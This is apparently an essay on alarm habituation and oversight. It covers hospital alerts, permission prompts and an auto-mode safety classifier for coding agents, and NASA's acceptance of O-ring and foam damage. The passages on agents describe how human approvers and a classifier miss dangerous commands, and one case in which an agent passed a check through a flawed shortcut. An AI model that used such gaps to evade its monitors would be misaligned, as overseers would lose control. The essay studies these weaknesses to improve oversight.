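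The rule assumes that responding prevents the loss. If it works only some of the time, p × L should be multiplied by e, the probability that the response succeeds. After nineteen notes that changed nothing, the reviewer might put the chance that another will work at 3%. The expected benefit is then 3, less than the cost of 4, so it is rational to stop writing notes. But refusing to approve the code still keeps that fault out of the software, so e stays close to 1 for a refusal. The futility of the notes can therefore justify no longer commenting on the colleague's habits, but it doesn't justify approving the code.

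An experiment that separates habituation from learning has to hold the alarm's reliability fixed while the alarm repeats. Manzey and colleagues did this with 56 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers that might be faulty, and the students decided whether to send each one for rework while also doing arithmetic. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students first practised on 100 containers with feedback, then learned the alarm's exact record, so they had little left to learn about its reliability during the two blocks of 100 containers that followed, each about 13 minutes long.

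Practice widened the gap between the groups. By the second block, students in the 70% and 90% groups answered almost every alarm, while those in the 10% group answered only 16%. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so students could expect to gain points by answering alarms that were true more than half the time and ignoring those that were true less often. Many students did roughly that. In the three groups with a reliability of 50% or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them.

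The system detected 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones, and the researchers varied reliability by changing how many containers were faulty. These figures imply about 73 alarms per block in the 90% group and 42 in the 10% group. The students who saw the most alarms kept answering them, while those who saw the fewest mostly stopped. If repetition alone had worn down their responses, the reverse should have happened.

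This is the best evidence here that people keep responding to a repeated alarm if it is usually right. But the test lasted less than half an hour, and answering took only a few clicks. The experiment also recorded only whether students answered, so it would have missed a reaction that weakened but was still strong enough to make them answer, as in the reviewer's seven objections before the first approval. A reviewer who has seen the same real fault every week for a year might behave differently, and no experiment has kept an alarm's reliability constant for that long.

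### Repeated reminders in primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of repetition and workload over a much longer period. They analysed three and a half years of electronic health records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

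Each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, after adjustment for other differences between clinicians. The number of patients a clinician saw and the number of appointments were not reliably associated with acceptance. Separately, acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with an above-average share of repeats accepted 17.0% of their reminders, compared with 25.4% for the rest.

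These comparisons are between clinicians, so they don't show that any one clinician's response weakened. Some clinicians may have received more repeats because they had rejected the originals. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 87.9% of its repeats, and those who dismissed a drug alert dismissed 99.9% of its repeats. This looks more like a stable judgment than a fading response. Even when clinicians accepted the first reminder, they dismissed 51.9% of the repeats, perhaps because they had already done what it asked. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a rough proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not check a million alerts by hand. In terms of the rule, a repeated reminder often has a low p.

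Ancker and colleagues tested for a fading response more directly by following six new reminders for at least six months. If clinicians became desensitized, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed that pattern, and the researchers suspect acceptance fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere later in the season. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

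This is useful evidence against a large, steady decline over months, but it could easily miss habituation. The acceptance rates were monthly, and in the security-warning experiments much of the drop in attention came within two or three exposures, so a clinician could have habituated to a new reminder within the first month. The typical clinician was also already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, and may have been habituated to a new one in the same format from the start.

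Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard that did find a decline. Alerts asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. This is closer to habituation than most hospital alarm results because the researchers tracked responses to one kind of alert over time. But the doctors may instead have learned that few of their patients were suitable, or lost interest in the trial. Ignoring a recruitment alert is also much less obviously harmful than ignoring an alarm for a failing heart.

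### Alarms that people miss and alarms they override

An evaluator may fail to act on an alarm because they missed it, or because they noticed it and decided to override it. Habituation can cause misses without any decision, while the rational account mainly concerns overrides. Many studies combine the two. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 57.65% of responses to intensive care alarms as ineffective, a category that covered delaying, ignoring, silencing and switching off alarms without investigating. Staff who silenced an alarm had noticed it, but those who ignored one may not have.

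Observation and interviews suggest that much of what people call alarm fatigue consists of overrides. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) describes nurses who decided how to respond based on the patient's condition and the situation, in a setting where as few as 1% of alarms are clinically important. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at the wrong time. One said a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status was not a priority when they had opened the chart for another purpose. Some participants felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

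Interviews are better at finding overrides than misses, because people can't report an alarm they never noticed. An override in a computer log may also be less deliberate than it looks. Ancker and colleagues describe a simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians under time pressure mishandled some alerts through automatic actions, without conscious attention. Because they had clicked something, an ordinary log could have recorded a decision they never consciously made. The people who installed risky phone apps while still rating the permissions as worrying may have done much the same.

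Recent reviews don't resolve how much each problem contributes. Of the 48 studies of alerting covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects, including ignored alarms, 14 found positive effects, and four found mixed effects. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* deals mostly with stress and wellbeing, and cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses reported stress and sleep disturbances related to alarms. However, distressed nurses might still answer alarms as quickly as anyone else. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than those who received fewer than 10. The study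 compared different nurses and relied partly on their own reports, so it can't show how repetition affected any one of them.

People ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students look at a container's actual readings before deciding how to respond to an alarm. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked almost all of them, and nobody in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90%. Students ignored slightly fewer alarms in the second block than in the first. In a third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

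The rule helps explain this if checking costs less than responding. Suppose a check costs 1 and always reveals whether the alarm is true, while the loss and the cost of responding are still 100 and 4. For an alarm with a 2% chance of being true, ignoring it has an expected cost of 2 and responding costs 4. Checking first costs 1, plus 4 in the 2% of cases when the alarm is true, for an average of 1.08. Ignoring the alarm was reasonable when the only alternative was a full response, but checking first is now the better choice.

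The students may have checked more than was worthwhile. The three groups with a reliability of 50% or less completed about 19% fewer arithmetic orders than the corresponding groups in the first experiment, who couldn't check. A fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload affected how students dealt with alarms. The size of the possible loss also matters. Wiczorek and Meyer found that people rechecked more often when the situation seemed riskier, especially if the system was prone to false alarms.

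A code reviewer can usually check a warning by reading the line it refers to. If a reviewer stops checking warnings that have always been correct, unreliability can't be the reason. The reviewer might just be rushed, so a fair test would allow enough time and compare the familiar warning with an equally reliable one for a new kind of fault.

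## Approving the actions of AI agents

Suppose the junior colleague is now a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software and can run commands and edit files by itself. Some of its mistakes could cause damage before anyone reviews the code. It might delete a database or send a password to an outside server, and the finished program might show no trace of either. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before they act. The user's answer is an oversight signal, because a refusal stops the action.

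### What the user sees

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it pauses before running a command or changing a file. A permission prompt shows the proposed action, which the user can approve or refuse. The user can also tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

Agents differ in how often they ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn the requests off. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, never asked. Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own actions even under the setting "Needs approval", for example when it created an email draft. So a user who sees few prompts can't assume that the agent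 has done little.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Some look at only one part of the request, such as the file name. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

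A permission prompt looks much the same each time, but the command inside it changes. Users may therefore miss a new command, just as most participants in a study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues at first missed a new message.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The largest test of permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers were told it was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured.

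Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier in auto mode, a setting in which a language model, not the user, decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed, which is enough to work out the rest:

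| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

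The fall from 17% to 5% measures how much less people check after repeated approval. It doesn't show a weaker reaction to a recurring failure, because the earlier prompts were mostly harmless and each tester saw only one planted command. The testers may have habituated to the look of the prompt, grown tired, or learned that the requests were nearly always safe. In Jeremy Wolfe's search experiments, people also missed more targets when targets were rare.

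Each tester contributed one result, so the decline is also a comparison between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous command was randomised. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been different from the start, perhaps getting that far because they approved everything quickly.

Even taken at face value, the decline explains few of the misses. If the testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, which still leaves 874 of the 910 misses. Testers were already missing most dangerous commands early in the session, so shorter sessions would not have helped much. This doesn't rule out habituation, since it can set in within a few exposures and some testers may have been clicking through similar prompts for months.

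Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they got worse at recognising danger or became less willing to refuse anything. If, for example, they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout while their detection of dangerous ones fell from 17% to 5%, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.93 to 0.24. If they started at the same 3% but only became less willing to refuse, d′ would have stayed at 0.93 and refusals of harmless commands would have dropped to about 0.5%. The records of ordinary prompts in the same sessions could show which happened.

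The headline comparison calls for caution. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and developers might look harder at a command aimed at their own database. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

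### When more of the requests are out of bounds

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

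Danger was rare in Anthropic's study, which could explain part of the gap. Yan's plain-language descriptions could also explain part of it, because participants didn't have to decipher a command. The failures in Yan's study were also milder and more debatable. 88% of its participants let the assistant phone the airport without being asked to, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

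Showing people fewer prompts did not lead them to refuse more of the out-of-scope actions, which suggests that the number of prompts was not the main problem. In a second group, a language model handled the actions it considered safe and left each participant with ten prompts, including all seven for out-of-scope actions. These participants approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts.

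A third group wrote rules in advance for categories such as spending money, and mostly chose to be asked each time. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. Selection could explain some of that difference, because people who had banned a category were never asked about it. Yan's sessions had at most 18 prompts, so they provide little evidence about how someone responds after answering several hundred.

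### What developers do with real prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which is more telling because it shows they haven't stopped objecting in general. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, since someone can reject a safe plan because they would rather build the program another way.

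About 62% of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In the terms used for hospital alarms, these are overrides rather than misses. They make the 97% harder to interpret, because the people most tired of prompts may no longer be answering any.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This points to habituation more directly than an approval rate does, though people may misjudge how their own attention has changed. In the same survey, 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, fading attention to routine requests would matter less. But users have to notice that a request is risky before they can give it more care,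 and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review agents' actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. A developer who would catch a missing input check in an agent's code might therefore still approve a command that deletes the database.

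Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely than those who didn't to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey covered one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone had become less careful.

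### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A user who stops reading prompts may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it.

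Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the oversight signal has moved from approvals to interruptions, and anyone who analyzed only approvals would mistake the move for a decline. The result is also some evidence against a general loss of interest, which should have reduced interruptions too. It doesn't rule out habituation to the prompts, which could be one reason people turned them off.

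The rise in interruptions is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. These users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Many interruptions have little to do with catching failures. Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

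An evaluator should object less as the learner improves, so fewer objections can also mean that there is less to object to. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interrupting an agent works best for failures that take time, such as spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, and works poorly for a command that wipes a database in a second. Irreversible actions like this seem uncommon. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its wider customer base, though a single one can do serious damage.

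### Failures that no prompt reveals

Approving actions and interrupting them both depend on the evaluator being able to see the failure. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes oversight in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. The researchers set up a task, let the agent run without watching it continuously, and then examined its output and the record of its steps.

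In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

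If an evaluator checked only the results, this agent could repeat the mistake indefinitely without the evaluator noticing, so the evaluator would have nothing to habituate to. A permission prompt probably wouldn't have helped either, because a request to run an analysis script looks harmless. A lack of objections can therefore mean that the evaluator never detected the failure.

Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. The lead researcher in the laboratory used a quicker check when an agent had to classify a fly's leg movements. He looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase as the fly walks. If they didn't, something was wrong with the data. But a graph can look right when every label is off by one video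 frame, an error that can arise because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. Passi and Singh didn't measure whether anyone's attention to these graphs faded with use.

### Can an automated reviewer habituate?

A program doesn't get sensory or muscle fatigue, but its objections could still weaken as a failure recurs, depending on what information it receives.

The simplest case is a fixed classifier that scores each action on its own. It treats the twentieth identical command like the first because its input includes nothing about the earlier 19. Its verdicts can still vary by chance. Yan had a language model label ten ambiguous software tools ten times each, with no record of its earlier answers, and five of the tools received different action labels on different runs. If such a reviewer blocked a command seven times and then allowed it, this chance variation might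 be mistaken for habituation.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken during the session. This history grows over time, so earlier events can affect later verdicts. The flat block rate in the August study is good evidence that a long history alone doesn't make the classifier more lenient. But the history in that study was mostly harmless, as it was for the human testers, so the result doesn't show what would happen after 20 attempts at the same dangerous action.

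The classifier's known mistakes suggest that a user's approval could weaken its later objections. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger correctly but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A tired user who approves a bad command once might therefore make the classifier more likely to allow the next one, though this effect would come from the approval rather than from repetition.

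An experiment could test whether repetition alone weakens a model's objections to a failure or whether the model treats past approval as permission. Researchers would have the same model review the same final action after different histories: 20 harmless actions, 20 attempts at the failure that were all blocked, or 20 attempts that were all approved. Fewer objections after the blocked attempts than after the harmless actions would show an effect of repetition, while a drop only after the approved attempts would show that the model was treating approval as permission. This is much easier to test in a model than in a person, because researchers can restart a model from exactly the same state.

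Removing the history would prevent both effects. Anthropic tried showing the classifier only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The full version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. A reviewer that can't see what the user wants is harder to mislead about consent, but it would probably annoy people enough that some would switch it off.

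The classifier has also done well in other tests, though most of them come from Anthropic too. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

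A fixed classifier doesn't get used to a recurring failure, but it doesn't learn from missing one either. Its average miss rate can be misleading for such failures. Suppose an agent attempts the same dangerous command three times and the classifier blocks 89% of such commands. If each verdict were independent, the chance that at least one attempt got through would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. If the classifier always gave the same verdict on the same command, the chance would stay at 11%, but a command it allowed once would get through every time.

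Claude Code has a separate rule for repeated blocks. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops relying on the classifier and asks the user to approve actions manually. Repetition therefore triggers a stronger response, the opposite of habituation, but the decision now falls to a human, and human evaluators approved 86% of the dangerous commands in the August study. A user who has seen no prompts for an hour might read this one more closely, particularly if told that the classifier had just blocked the agent three times.

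## How organisations come to accept a recurring failure

Claude Code's rule for repeated blocks makes recurrence a reason for closer scrutiny, but an organisation's rules can also reduce scrutiny of a failure once it has happened before. Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this process, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She asks why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although its engineers had known for years about damage to a critical seal. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

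In Vaughan's account, engineers find damage the design didn't allow for and treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it and conclude that the risk is tolerable. Managers formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies and returns safely. The organisation now regards that much damage as normal, so next time only something worse will count as a warning. Each step can look reasonable to the people taking it. The news site Spaceflight Now quotes Vaughan's description of an "incremental descent into poor judgment" by well-intentioned managers.

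### O-ring damage before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn on a ring was a failure by that standard.

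In a 1977 test, before the shuttle's first flight, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. The NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint because the backup ring might not seal. It then waived its requirement for a backup so that the shuttle could keep flying.

The commission's history of the damage shows what happened after each of the main discoveries:

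| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | The next flight's reviews did not consider it |
| STS-6, April 1983 | Heat reached primary rings in both nozzle joints | The next flight's review did not mention it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | NASA accepted that some erosion might recur |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | NASA called the risk acceptable |
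| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

The 1984 decision set an accepted range for erosion. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. That left a margin of about 5%.

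Flight 51-C took off after unusually cold weather, with the O-rings at 53°F. Thiokol concluded that the cold had made a leak more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the time of NASA's top-level review, its 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page, which left out temperature. Part of the justification on that page for accepting the risk was the backup ring, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring two years earlier.

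The O-ring damage on shuttle flight 51-B was nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak test whose pressure had been too low to reveal that the ring wasn't sealing, so they doubled the pressure. But air from the test also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. Nozzle joints had problems on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each ring sealed.

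Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, imposed the launch constraint in July 1985. It allowed flights to continue if his staff showed before each launch that the latest damage was within their experience. The Presidential Commission counted six consecutive waivers. In December, a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the problem while his team was still trying to solve it. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's last launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

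### Foam loss before Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia to another fault that it had seen many times. Insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank, although the design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or the vehicle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which they were available. Marks on the shuttles' undersides suggested that it had happened on the other missions too.

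Some of the largest pieces of lost foam came from the left bipod ramp, a section shaped by hand near one of the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 missions with pictures good enough to tell, or about 10%. NASA normally classified such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, which meant that someone had to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch.

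After the first known loss, in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, although the paperwork didn't mention any fix to the foam. After the second, in 1990, engineers made small holes in nearby foam to release trapped gas. After the third, in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted risk" while another said foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA didn't notice the fourth and fifth losses until the board had it re-examine old pictures.

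NASA was also loosening its rules for other foam losses. In 1992, it for the first time launched a mission before resolving the debris anomaly from the previous one. By 1993, it was closing some anomalies on the grounds that the debris was "in-family", or within its experience.

The sixth loss from the ramp occurred in October 2002, on mission STS-112. A piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, but managers refused, for the first time after a known loss from this ramp. They asked the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix, and let the deadline slip until after the next two missions. At the review before the first of those missions, the tank's project manager argued that it was safe to fly, partly because foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

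Columbia flew the second mission, in January 2003. Foam from the left ramp broke away 81.7 seconds after launch and, as Spaceflight Now reports, breached the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, and its crew of seven died.

### A comparison with habituation

The engineers mostly reacted more to the O-ring damage as it recurred, so if anything they became sensitized to it rather than habituated. Nobody raised the first erosion at the next flight's reviews, but by 1985 the damage had prompted an 18-page analysis, a launch constraint and a task force at Thiokol. That July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a failed joint could kill people. His colleague R. V. Ebeling came to think that the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the problem.

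NASA also never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before the Challenger accident, so that response could not have faded. Instead, managers came to accept more damage. In signal detection terms, they required more evidence of danger before objecting to this kind of failure, while their ability to detect it stayed the same or improved.

Some of the managers who approved the Challenger launch had never received the warnings, so habituation doesn't explain why they didn't object. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent O-ring problems. It thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

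The history does resemble habituation in one respect. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that he imposed the constraint because erosion of a backup ring was new. Damage to primary rings in the field joints, which connect the booster's main segments, was already familiar and led to no constraint. Yet the field joints were more dangerous because their backup rings were less likely to seal, and one of these joints failed on Challenger.

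NASA's rules also gave new problems more attention than familiar ones. Its engineers could classify a problem as "in-family" if they had already experienced, analysed and understood it. The commission found that tracking only anomalies outside previous experience let major problems drop out of the reporting system. An organisation with such a rule will respond less to a repeated failure even if none of its members has habituated to it.

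This difference affects the remedy. A person's habituation can fade during a holiday and ends when they leave, but a written justification remains and passes to new staff. Mulloy joined the booster programme a year after the first erosion, and the one-page justification in 1985 referred to the 1984 review. If a software team's guidelines said that a missing input check was acceptable on internal pages, a new reviewer might approve one on their first day.

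NASA's response to foam strikes weakened, so Columbia fits habituation better than Challenger does. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares the accident with a mission in December 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. On the second day of that flight, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. NASA also discovered the strike on Columbia on the second day, but its managers declined to have the crew inspect the shuttle or to request pictures of it in orbit. Columbia had no robotic arm on that flight, but this doesn't explain why the managers declined to request pictures.

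The board attributed the difference partly to a lack of institutional memory. NASA seems to have forgotten one of its most alarming examples, which is almost the opposite of habituation, where an organisation stops reacting to an event because it has seen it too often. Managers were also under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station, and the board concluded that this had probably influenced how they handled the October foam loss.

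### Why a safe landing is weak evidence

Each safe return seemed to confirm that the decision to fly had been right. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared this reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette".

Suppose engineers think a shuttle design's risk of destroying the vehicle on any flight is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.999^24, or about 98%, at the lower risk and 0.99^24, or about 79%, at the higher risk. The safe flights are therefore only about 1.24 times as likely at the lower risk, and should raise the engineers' confidence in that figure from 50% to 55%. A single safe flight should raise it from 50% to 50.2%.

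The damage that inspectors find after a safe landing is much stronger evidence about the risk than the landing itself. Suppose erosion occurs on 10% of flights if the risk is low and 60% if it is high. After one safe flight with erosion, someone who was 50% confident that the risk was low should become only about 14% confident. If they counted the flight only as a success, they would instead become slightly more confident.

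The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. At Challenger's last launch, its rings were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The night before, managers had looked for a link between temperature and ring damage only among flights with damage, and saw no clear pattern. Including the flights without damage would have revealed one, since rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

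Only flights on which the ramp shed foam could show whether a shuttle would survive such a loss. Photographs show six of these before Columbia's last mission, so the relevant record was those six flights rather than all 112 earlier ones. Even if each loss had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would have ended safely about 5% of the time (0.61^6), so six safe landings can't rule out a risk that high at the usual 95% confidence level. If the ramp shed foam on 10% of all flights, including those without good pictures, there would have been about 11 safe landings after foam loss, which still couldn't rule out a risk of nearly 24%.

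NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% probability that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The calculation left out three known foam losses and treated the left ramp as no riskier than the right one, which no one had ever seen lose foam.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager who took risky shortcuts on an unmanned spacecraft project. The shortcuts were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success, and lower after a failure. They seem to have judged the decisions largely by the outcome.

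In another of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving when a storm might damage it. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more likely to drive, even though they had the same information about the probability of damage as the other participants. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that a near miss makes a given probability feel less dangerous. Similarly, a reviewer who approves code with a missing check and sees no attack follow may feel safer approving code with the same flaw again. However, these experiments don't track one evaluator's response to the same failure over a long period.

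### Objections to the concept

The most obvious objection is hindsight. After an accident, the warnings that preceded it stand out, while people easily forget similar warnings that came to nothing. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, describes the commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the danger, but that is much easier to say once the outcome is clear. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster project, says that NASA kept very good records of anomalies but had a lot of them. Someone who starts with the Challenger accident will find a series of accepted warnings, but might find a similar series for a part that never failed.

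Vaughan tried to guard against hindsight by reconstructing what people knew at the time, but that doesn't solve the problem of choosing cases because they ended badly. A better test would take every anomaly NASA accepted in a given year and see which later caused serious harm. Without that comparison, Challenger and Columbia can show how an organisation might come to accept a dangerous failure, but not how often acceptance leads to disaster.

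Some of the evidence against NASA doesn't depend on hindsight. Thiokol had predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion. Seven months before the accident, inspectors measured 0.171 inches. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Presidential Commission, told Mulloy that this result should have made him doubt the analysis of the other joints too.

The failed prediction also helps answer another objection, that the concept could apply to any relaxed standard. Engineers often have good reason to relax a standard as they learn more about a system. Their case is stronger if they understand the cause of the deviation and the deviation stays within the limits they predicted. NASA kept flying even though the damage had exceeded the predicted limit, and the commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed.

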